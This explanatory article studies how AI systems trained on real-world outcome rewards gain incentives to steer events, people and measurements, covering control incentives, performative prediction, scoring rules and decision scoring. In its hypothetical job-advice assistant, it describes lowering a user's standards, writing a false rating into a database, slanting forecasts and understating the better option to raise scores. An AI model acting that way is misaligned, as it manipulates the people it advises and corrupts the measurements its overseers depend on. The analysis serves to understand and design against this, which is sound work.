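# When AI systems are rewarded for real-world outcomes: incentives to steer events, people and measurements

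## Rewarding an AI for what happens after it speaks or acts

An outcome reward is a training score that depends on what happens after an AI system produces its output. A forecast might be scored by an election result, a sales pitch by a completed sale, and a piece of advice by the rating a user gives a month later. The score can rise because the system predicted or advised well. It can also rise through steering, which means raising the reward by changing the event, the person or the measurement instead of predicting or advising better. Training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, so a system can learn to steer without anything like a plan.

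### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that earned more reward more likely. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training methods for language models, uses the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater mostly at random, but over many attempts it settles on a sensible policy. The reward depends only on the room's temperature, so nobody has to judge the thermostat's choices.

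A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Training it further for a particular purpose is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model, using the reward model's scores as the reward. As the textbook points out, this setup leaves out much of the thermostat's situation. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Nobody has to act on the answer before the reward arrives. An outcome reward, by contrast, depends on what happens in the world after the model acts.

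### One assistant, three scores

Suppose a company trains an assistant to help people decide whether to take a job, and a user, Ana, asks about an offer from a firm in another city. The company could score the assistant's forecast. For example, the assistant might give a 70% chance that Ana will be working at the firm in a year, and the company would check a year later whether she is. The company could instead pay an experienced careers adviser to grade the assistant's advice the same afternoon. Or it could wait a year, ask Ana to rate her satisfaction from 1 to 10, and use her rating as the reward.

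The forecast score rewards a match between the stated probability and what happened, so an accurate forecast that Ana will turn the job down earns as much as an accurate forecast that she will take it and stay. The satisfaction score rewards a high number, whatever the assistant predicted. The adviser's grade rewards advice that looks good to an expert before anyone knows how it turned out. The forecast and satisfaction scores can be given only after the outcome, so both are outcome rewards.

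### The causal chain and the control incentive

In Ana's case, the assistant's output is a message about the offer. She reacts by forming a view of the offer, accepting or declining it, and taking certain expectations into whatever she does next. The event is how the following year goes. At the end of that year, somebody takes a measurement, either from a survey answer or an employment record, and the company's software turns it into a reward. Ana's reaction can also affect the measurement without changing the event. What she has come to expect from a job will directly influence her survey answer, even if the year went exactly as it would have gone anyway.

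Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a test for chains like this one. They draw a diagram with a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward and nodes for the variables in the world, and they put an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. A control incentive on some variable X is a reason to influence X, and it can arise when the system's decision affects X and X affects the reward. (Their own term is "instrumental control incentive".) The exact definition asks a counterfactual question. Let the decision change X and leave everything else as it was; does the expected reward change? In symbols, the incentive is present if, for every optimal policy,

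E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

where U is the reward and U(X_d) is the reward that results when X alone takes the value that decision d would have given it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when one can follow the arrows from the decision to the reward by a path that passes through X.

Their worked example is a recommender system that chooses posts to earn clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the diagram permits a control incentive on the user's later opinions. It permits none on the user's earlier opinions because the choice of post can't change them, even though they also affect clicks.

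In Ana's chain, her reaction, the event and the measurement all lie between the assistant's output and its reward. The assistant can have a control incentive for each of them, so there are three possible routes for steering.

An assistant rewarded for forecast accuracy can influence the event it forecasts. Suppose it puts the chance that Ana will still be at the firm in a year at 95%. Ana reads this, signs a two-year lease near the office, and stays because of the lease. The forecast helped cause the outcome, and the assistant earns a high score whether or not staying was good for her. A forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts is called a performative prediction, and it doesn't have to come from an AI. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of inflation forecasts, which affect inflation by changing how consumers behave.

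The satisfaction score is the clearest example of a reward that the assistant can raise by influencing the person. The assistant may lower Ana's standards without improving her job, by writing that her other options were poor and that people in her field rarely enjoy their work. A year later she gives the job an 8 when she would otherwise have given it a 5. Whether this is manipulation, roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, depends on facts such as whether the claims were true.

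The assistant can also raise the score without changing the job or Ana's opinion of it. If it sends out the survey, it can do so in the week when bonuses arrive. If it can write to the company's database, it can enter a 10 itself. This is measurement tampering, which makes the recorded outcome look good without improving the actual outcome.

The adviser's grade closes most of these routes, because nothing that happens to Ana afterwards can affect it. But the advice still affects the grade through the adviser's impression, so the assistant has a control incentive on that impression, and advice can impress an expert without being good. Everitt and colleagues treat the worry that an advanced AI might manipulate its human overseer as an instance of the same structure.

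A control incentive is not a fault in itself. If the assistant helps Ana negotiate shorter hours and she is happier for it, the reward rises along the same arrows as in the bad cases, yet this is what the company was hoping for. The diagram therefore cannot distinguish help from steering. It also shows only whether an incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know what affects what.

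An incentive also does not determine how a system behaves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, stress that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because its data are limited, its training is too short, its capacity is low, or training has settled on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best available. They add that a system with little power over people may have nothing to gain from trying to change them. The control incentive is best read as showing where steering would increase reward, not whether a given system has learned to steer.

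### Scoring forecasts so that honesty pays

Forecasting deserves separate treatment, because there the right choice of formula removes one source of dishonesty altogether. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the outcome, and returns a score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the standard definition. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a forecaster who states the probabilities p when the outcome really follows the probabilities q. The rule is proper if

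S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q,

and strictly proper if every p other than q does strictly worse. In words, no forecaster can expect to gain by stating anything other than what they believe. The definition holds q fixed while p varies, which amounts to assuming that the forecast does not affect the event.

Two strictly proper rules are in wide use. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened. For a yes/no event, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, this is

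y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p).

The quadratic score is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. For a yes/no event this simplifies to

1 − 2(y − p)².

The squared error (y − p)² is a common measure called the Brier score, and the quadratic score is the Brier score negated and rescaled. Some authors treat the score as a penalty. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), for example, honesty gives the lowest expected penalty instead of the highest expected score.

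A check with numbers is short. Suppose that the true chance of Ana being at the firm in a year is 70%, and that nothing the assistant writes will change it. The expected scores for various stated probabilities are these:

| Stated probability | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.632 | 0.56 |
| 70% | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 80% | −0.639 | 0.56 |
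| 90% | −0.765 | 0.50 |

Both columns peak at 70%. For the quadratic score a little algebra shows why. The expected score equals

1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The last term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when p equals q. The middle term depends only on q. If the assistant's words don't affect q, the middle term is constant, and the assistant can raise its expected score only by reporting q more accurately. If its words can change q, it may also be able to raise its score through the middle term, so accurate reporting is no longer guaranteed to maximize the expected score.

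The satisfaction score never had such a guarantee, because there is no true value that Ana's rating is supposed to match. A higher rating earns more reward, whether it rose because of good advice or for some other reason.

### Why developers want outcome rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check a model's answer automatically and use the result as the reward. Many other tasks, such as advising someone on whether to move to another city, have no answer key.

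Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,120 yes/no questions about politics, economics and business. The model received news published up to a cutoff date, wrote out its reasoning and stated a probability. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, and the reward was the logarithmic score of the forecast. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the original model was only slightly better than that. The trained model also did better than a model from the same family about seven times its size, which scored 0.211.

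That is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach forecasting, but it is no evidence about steering. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes as independent of the model, which had to be true in their experiment because the events were over before training began. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses live events. The system stores each forecast, waits for the event, and then computes the reward and updates the model. Three open-source models improved over successive days of this training. When forecasts come before the events, whether the outcome is independent of the model depends on whether anyone who can affect it acts on the forecast.

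A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy in expectation, but training uses a finite set of results, so it is not guaranteed to produce an honest forecaster even when the model has no influence on events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for long enough may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, and describes this as a likely sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly.

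Outside forecasting, rewarding outcomes has a more direct appeal because users want results. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the fullest case for it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to what they call "prejudgement", in which an expert grades an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained on such grades cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. In Ana's case, the careers adviser might mark down an unusual suggestion that would have worked very well. Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded rewards" from the environment, such as heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a language tutor. They also count people's reports of what happened to them, such as how tired they are after exercise, so Ana's rating a year later would qualify.

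The argument about experts seems right, but it is less clear that grounded rewards are safe to optimise. Silver and Sutton recognise that a single fixed signal may not give users what they want. They suggest letting the user's goal determine how the system combines signals, and using the user's satisfaction to correct the combination over time. But that correction depends on the satisfaction the user reports, and the system talks to the user. The system therefore again has a control incentive on the person, this time through the feedback meant to correct it. An online reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues more broadly that making such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare is not straightforward.

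Several kinds of evidence help show whether AI systems act on these incentives. Mathematical results establish what a system would do if it maximised its reward perfectly. Training experiments, many of them with simulated people, test whether ordinary training produces the steering policies that the mathematics allows. Studies of deployed systems involve real users, but it is harder to isolate the reward as the cause of a system's behaviour. People whose pay depends on results have long faced a similar incentive, and their conduct is informative so far as the comparison with machines holds. Tests of alternative reward designs help show how much of the incentive developers can remove while keeping a system worth using.

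## Forecasts that change the events they forecast

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can expect to score best by reporting its true beliefs, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyzed machine learning models whose predictions do affect outcomes. One of their examples is a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank's model may fit its past records very well and still understate the risk for the customers it now affects.

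Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for forecasts that can influence the event they predict. A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast has a better expected score, counting each forecast's effect on the event. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a better expected score when the event's probability is held at the value this forecast produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, the forecasts that remain accurate after people have reacted to them. The optimal and stable forecasts both equal the true probability if forecasts don't influence the event, but they usually differ if forecasts do.

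### A weak influence and a strong one

Take the assistant that forecasts whether Ana will still be at the firm in a year, and suppose it tells her the forecast. Write p for the forecast and q for the chance that she stays after reading it. Suppose that

q = 0.48 + 0.2p,

so that every ten points added to the forecast add two points to the chance. (This is an example of Perdomo and colleagues, a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast, with numbers filled in.) A forecast of 60% leads to a chance of 60%, and no other forecast is a fixed point.

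The expected quadratic score is

S = 1 − 2q + 4pq − 2p².

Substituting for q gives 0.04 + 1.52p − 1.2p², which is highest at a forecast of 63.3%. Ana's chance of staying is then 60.7%, so the best-scoring forecast overstates it by 2.7 percentage points.

Now suppose Ana is more easily influenced, so that q = 0.3 + 0.5p. The fixed point is still 60%, but the expected score simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2p, which rises with the forecast all the way to 100%. The assistant therefore scores best by forecasting a 100% chance that Ana will stay, even though the actual chance given that forecast is 80%.

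| Response to the forecast | Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.48 + 0.2p | 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.520 |
| q = 0.48 + 0.2p | 63.3% (best score) | 60.7% | 0.521 |
| q = 0.3 + 0.5p | 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.520 |
| q = 0.3 + 0.5p | 100% (best score) | 80% | 0.600 |

The reason is that scoring rules reward predictability as well as accuracy. Besides the penalty of 2(p − q)² for misreporting, the quadratic score deducts 2q(1 − q) for the event's uncertainty, even from an honest forecaster. This deduction is largest at 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. In the strong case, moving Ana's chance from 60% to 80% reduces the deduction by 0.16, while the penalty for misreporting is only 0.08.

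Calculus separates the two effects. If s is the number of points by which the chance moves for each point of forecast, then

dS/dp = 4(q − p) + s(4p − 2).

The term 4(q − p) rewards moving the forecast p towards the true probability q, and is zero at a fixed point, where the two are equal. The term s(4p − 2) rewards influence. It is still positive at an honest forecast of 60%, so a slightly higher forecast scores better. Where the best forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the two terms cancel, so p − q = s(p − 0.5). The misstatement, p − q, is therefore the influence, s, multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%.

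If s is negative, a higher forecast makes the event less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts congestion there. The forecaster then scores better by understating the chance of a likely event. With q = 0.84 − 0.4p, for example, the fixed point is again 60%, but the best-scoring forecast is 57.8%, which results in a chance of 60.9%. Whether s is positive or negative, the forecaster makes the event slightly more certain than an honest forecast would.

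### Three honest answers about a bank

An event can have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after publication is

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate whenever one of the brackets is zero, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. If the newspaper prints 10%, most depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%, but if it prints 90%, enough of them panic to raise the chance to 90%. The newspaper therefore can't use accuracy to choose among the three numbers, though the choice matters to depositors.

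The quadratic rule does not favour the calm outcome either. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same expected score, 0.82, because the event is equally predictable in both cases. The middle fixed point earns only 0.52, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule a fixed point lying between others is never the best-scoring one. The highest-scoring forecast is 100%, which earns 0.892. It is not a fixed point, because it produces a run with probability 94.6%. A forecaster that maximised this score would therefore make a run very likely, even with no preference about whether the bank survived.

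### How far the best-scoring forecast can stray

The same problem arises beyond the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule there are worlds with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that if the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero. For the best-scoring forecast to be such a fixed point, the reward for influence would have to be zero exactly where the forecast is accurate, which would be a coincidence.

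How inaccurate the forecast can be depends on three quantities:

inaccuracy ≤ (influence × slope) / curvature.

Influence is the most that the true probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast. The slope is how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the event becomes more or less likely, so it measures the gain from shifting the event. The curvature measures how sharply misreporting lowers the expected score. For a yes/no event under the quadratic rule, the bound is the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%, so it is at most half the influence. Ana's weak case meets the bound exactly (0.2 × 13.3 points is 2.7 points). When the influence is below 1, the forecast's distance from the fixed point is at most the bound divided by one minus the influence, which is 3.3 points here.

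The same calculation for the logarithmic rule gives a maximum error of about 22% of the influence, less than half the quadratic figure. This makes the logarithmic rule look somewhat better than it is, because an error of one percentage point matters much more at 1% than at 50%. When Oesterheld and colleagues measured errors in log odds, which account for this difference, the errors remained high for events that were nearly certain or nearly impossible.

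They also simulated events with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear responses, obtaining results for 948 events. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth averaged 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The location of the fixed point affected this distance somewhat more than the strength of the forecast's influence did, because the forecaster has more to gain when the probabilities are already lopsided. Real audiences may not respond like random matrices, so the simulations make it plausible that sizeable errors are common but don't show how large they would be for an actual forecaster.

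### Changing the scoring rule

The bound suggests choosing a rule whose slope is small everywhere compared with its curvature. An exponential rule does this for yes/no events. If the honest score grows like e^(Kp), the slope is K·e^(Kp) and the curvature is K²·e^(Kp), so the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K at every probability. A designer who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can therefore make K large enough to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired.

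However, this scoring rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained on such a rule might forecast badly where the stakes are low. They prove that every proper scoring rule with the same guarantee has this defect, and that it worsens exponentially as the guarantee tightens.

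The exponential rule does not remove the preference between fixed points either. Under this rule, the score for an honest forecast rises with the probability of whichever outcome the designer listed first. If that outcome is the bank run, a forecast near 90% scores higher, and if it is the bank's survival, a forecast near 10% does. A designer who knew which outcome was good could list it first, but would then be rewarding the forecaster for bringing about an outcome, which is a poor incentive for a source of information.

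The near-solution for two outcomes fails when there are three or more. The forecaster can shift from one report to another that would earn the same score if honest, while the audience's reaction changes the true probabilities in a way that raises the forecaster's score. For example, in an election with three candidates, moving forecast probability from the second candidate to the third could make the leader more certain to win. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can prevent every such case. When the forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the error that the designer must tolerate shrinks at best in proportion to that influence.

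*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits, in which the user may investigate the forecaster and the expected penalty grows with the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Ana's weak case fits one of Chan's models, in which the chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. Her chance moves a fifth of the way from 60% towards whatever the assistant announces. By Chan's formula, an audit penalty equal to the squared gap, weighted as heavily as the Brier score, lowers the best forecast from 63.3% to 61.25%. Five times that weight lowers it to about 60.4%. No finite penalty lowers it to 60%, because the penalty for a tiny misstatement is negligible compared with the reward for influence.

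Chan's solution is to give the forecaster the same score whatever happens and keep the audit. The forecaster then gains nothing from the event's outcome and does best by avoiding the penalty. For a person, this amounts to a salary with a fine for misreporting. Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose the penalty on an algorithm, and that the model depends on the audit somehow detecting how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second problem seems more serious. A developer can easily subtract a penalty from a training score, but anyone who could calculate this penalty reliably would already have much of the information that the forecast was supposed to provide.

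The audit can also enforce misleading forecasts, because Chan's standard of honesty is the probability that held before the forecast. In a second model, confident forecasts push the chance of an event back towards 50%, as happens when a candidate's supporters don't vote because they expect an easy win. If the original chance is 90% and the forecaster reports 90%, the chance falls to 64.4%. The forecaster passes the audit, but readers who rely on the forecast are badly misinformed.

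### Training that takes the influence as given

Another approach keeps the scoring rule but changes which effects on the score count in training. It deletes the term s(4p − 2) from the formula for dS/dp and adjusts the forecast using 4(q − p) alone, which is how the score would change with the forecast if the event's probability stayed the same. The adjustment stops only at a fixed point, where p equals q.

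Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a common form of training gives a forecaster no credit for changing the event. It records the outcome, computes how a different forecast would have scored on that same outcome, and adjusts the forecaster accordingly. Reinforcement learning does credit a forecast for its effect on the event, so it aims at the performative optimum, the forecast that scores best once that effect is counted. Under the first kind of training, the incentive to influence events can still return indirectly, for instance if developers compare several training methods and keep the one whose forecasters accumulate the highest scores.

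Repeated retraining works on the same principle at a larger scale. Developers release a model, collect data from the world after it has reacted, then fit a new model to those data and release it. In Ana's weak case, a first forecast of 90% produces a chance of 66%. Forecasting 66% produces 61.2%, forecasting 61.2% produces 60.2%, and the sequence approaches 60%. For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. They also show that, under related conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, and that the gap shrinks as the model's influence on the data decreases.

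If the reaction to a forecast is too strong, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an event that is certain when the forecast is below 50% and impossible otherwise. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 100% and 0% forever, because there is no fixed point.

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for the optimum or a fixed point. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call the optimum typically more desirable because it has the lowest possible loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer fixed points because they want honest information. Oesterheld and colleagues have the better case when someone has to act on the forecast, because part of the optimum's lower loss may come from making the world easier to predict.

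According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, an optimal model is also much harder to reach than a stable one. Developers can check that a model is stable by looking only at the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, they must compare it with every other model on the data each of those models would have produced. This difficulty gives some protection against accidental steering. It gives less protection against a forecaster that can predict how people would react to forecasts it has never made. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a good enough simulation of the environment's response lets developers approach the optimum without affecting the real world.

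A forecaster that takes its influence as given makes honest forecasts, but it can still end up at the bad fixed point instead of the good one. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 55% and keeps retraining, it ends at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it ends at 90%, and the bank probably fails. The starting forecast determines where it ends, because the retrained forecaster doesn't aim for either fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage over a forecaster that selects its fixed point for a purpose. They suggest using such forecasters where the only fixed point is a desirable one, which requires somebody to know beforehand how the audience will react. Scoring the system only when nobody reads its answer would avoid the choice between fixed points by removing the influence itself.

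### Harm without an incentive

A forecast can also do damage when nothing in its model's training rewarded it for influencing events. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes models that researchers fit to old patient records and doctors then use to decide on treatment.

Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and the hospital now treats only patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped most.

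The usual check would not reveal this. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast ones used to survive six months, and that without radiotherapy only 30% of the fast group do. The model predicted that patients with fast tumours would do worse, and the gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to 30. Its discrimination, which is its ability to rank survivors above those who die, has improved because its use caused more patients with fast tumours to die within six months.

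Discrimination can also increase because patients benefit. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and treatment helps, the same rule would widen the gap by improving the survival of patients with good forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show, for a simplified setting with two kinds of patient and a uniform earlier policy, that one can judge harm from a change in discrimination only by knowing the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. They also find that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed anybody's outcome. So if a model changes outcomes and is accurate after its introduction, making it a fixed point, it must have been inaccurate under the old policy.

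*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with venovenous ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the patient's blood. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some stem-cell transplant recipients. Their survival could worsen without it, and if ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out because it had stopped treating them with it.

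Training that takes the forecast's influence as given doesn't solve this problem. The hospital could retrain on its new records and get a model that was more confident and just as harmful. Doctors need to know how a patient would do with the treatment and without it, but forecasts conditional on an action create their own incentives.

Researchers also disagree about whether a forecast's influence should be removed. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast a mortality forecast that leads doctors to withdraw care with a readmission forecast that turns out wrong because it prompts a follow-up visit that keeps the patient out of hospital. They report that some would correct for such effects, while others would welcome the good ones. They also cite the philosopher Khosrowi, who objects that correcting for the effects may throw away benefits,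 and that welcoming them may let values shape a model until nobody has reason to believe it.

### What the proofs take for granted

Recent theoretical work examines what developers can learn from a limited trial of such a system. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a model tested on a sample of users and then released to everyone. In the worst case, people's reactions make the forecasts come true in the sample but fail in the wider population, so the model looks far more accurate in the trial than it is after release. They derive limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with German labour-market records and a hypothetical job centre that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the centre assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee about how the model will perform elsewhere.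 Passing statistical tests after release is not enough to establish a model's value either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes forecasters that actively shape outcomes, yet whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and questions whether such forecasters are valuable.

The results on scoring rules rest on strong assumptions about the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that it has definite beliefs, knows how the event will respond to every forecast it could make, and picks the forecast with the highest expected score. It can influence the event only through the number it announces. A language model that also writes out its reasoning has many more ways to influence its reader, so in this respect the problem may be worse than the results suggest.

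On the other points, the ideal-forecaster analysis may overstate the problem. In Ana's weak case, the dishonest forecast improves the expected score by 0.0013. The scores of single forecasts vary so much by chance that a system comparing the two forecasts by trial would need about 60,000 tries of each before the expected difference was even as large as its standard error. In the strong case, it would need about a hundred. An ideal forecaster steers in both cases, but a system that learns from experience might never discover the opportunity in the weak case. It would very likely find the one in the strong case, provided that its training gives any credit for influence.

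## Advisers scored on what follows from their advice

A doctor needs two conditional forecasts, one with the treatment and one without it. Conditional forecasts give the probability of an outcome if somebody takes a given action. They can also remove a forecast's influence on the event it predicts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show with a simplified epidemic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them, so no single forecast can be accurate.

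Suppose the forecaster instead predicts the outcome under each policy. The chance of many cases is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both predictions stay correct after the policymakers read them and impose distancing. The predictions still influence what the policymakers do, but each one already assumes a particular action.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. When Ana asks how she will feel in a year if she accepts the job, the answer may also affect whether she signs a long lease, so the question has to specify the lease too. Hudson describes a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants without saying what they would order. The forecaster can still influence the order by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which makes a cheap dish more attractive.

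### Why an adviser may prefer the worse option

Even when announcing a conditional forecast does not change the probability it describes, the adviser's score depends on which action the decision-maker takes. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed the consequence with an example that Hudson repeats, adapted here to Ana. She has a 50% chance of being satisfied in a year if she accepts the job and a 25% chance if she declines it. She will take whichever option has the higher forecast, and the company will score the assistant's forecast for that option with a logarithmic rule.

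| Forecast if she accepts | Forecast if she declines | Ana's choice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | accepts | −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | declines | −0.562 |

The assistant scores better by understating how good the better job is. Ana never takes that job, so nobody can catch the lie by checking the forecast against events. The forecast that the company does check is accurate.

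The assistant gains because the result of declining is more predictable, and both the logarithmic and quadratic rules reward predictability. If Ana's chances were 95% and 80%, she and the assistant would prefer the same option. Their interests conflict when the worse option is more likely to fail than the better one is to succeed.

Hudson describes a more serious case, an intensive care unit where extra care would lower a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. Death without the extra care is easier to predict than survival with it. An honest forecaster would expect a logarithmic score of −0.325 if the unit withheld the care and a worse score, −0.500, if the unit provided it. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting the true 90% risk without extra care and an even higher risk with it, which makes the care look harmful.

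Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee both that the decision-maker takes the truly best action and that the adviser does strictly best by forecasting its result honestly. The proof assumes that there is one adviser and that the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Symmetry matters because it lets a designer score forecasts without first deciding which outcomes are good.

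Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for audiences that may react to forecasts in any way. If people choose the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to correct, the adviser may gain by giving a false forecast even for the action they take. Checking forecasts against events would then no longer show that the forecasts were honest.

### Choosing at random

One way out is for the decision-maker to give every action some chance of being taken. In the method of Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), the adviser's score is divided by the probability with which the decision-maker took the action. If action a has probability D(a), the adviser's expected total is

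Σ D(a) × [score for a / D(a)] = Σ (score for a).

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. Suppose Ana takes the option that looks better with probability 99% and the other with probability 1%. Honest forecasts now score −0.693 for accepting and −0.562 for declining, or −1.255 in total. Understating the job's chances at 20% lowers the total to −1.479, because Ana always has some chance of taking the job, in which case the company tests that forecast.

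The drawback is that Ana must sometimes take the option she believes is worse. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* confirms that she can't avoid this if experts are to have a strict incentive to be honest about every action. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Making the bad actions very rare doesn't help much in training, because developers then need enormous amounts of data. Dividing a score by 1% also makes it a hundred times larger, so a few unusual choices can dominate the results.

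The method is more attractive where mistakes do little harm and choices recur. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used strictly proper decision scoring rules in simulations where several agents each held part of the information. The agents learned from their scores to make reports that guided repeated choices. A hospital would probably not withhold useful care to score its advisers this way.

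Boeken and colleagues propose another method for recurring choices, which removes the reward for predictability. The company waits until n people have taken the same action on the same forecast f, finds the share r who were satisfied, and charges the adviser a penalty of

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Even with an accurate forecast, r will differ somewhat from f by chance. The second term corrects for this, so an honest forecast has an average penalty of zero whether the outcome is easy or hard to predict. The adviser no longer gains by making people decline the job. But if nobody accepts, its forecast for accepting goes untested, so it doesn't lose by making them decline either.

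### Giving the adviser a share in the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an adviser who recommends an action and is rewarded according to the result. They compare this to giving a consultant shares in the firm it advises. Each share pays a fixed amount per unit of the firm's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the firm. The consultant therefore wants the firm to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

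If the firm sells the shares at a range of prices, it also learns what the consultant expects. The consultant buys until the next share costs more than it is likely to pay, which reveals the expected utility of the recommended action. When expected utility is positive, a simple formula that does this is

payment = m·y − m²/2,

where m is the expected utility that the adviser reports and y is the utility that results. The expected payment is highest when m is accurate. If satisfaction counts as 1 and dissatisfaction as 0, the assistant expects 0.125 from recommending the job and reporting 0.5, but only 0.031 from recommending that Ana decline and reporting 0.25.

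For these two outcomes, the payment equals an accuracy score (minus half the Brier score) plus a bonus of half a point if Ana is satisfied. The bonus makes the rule asymmetric, so Othman and Sandholm's result does not apply to it.

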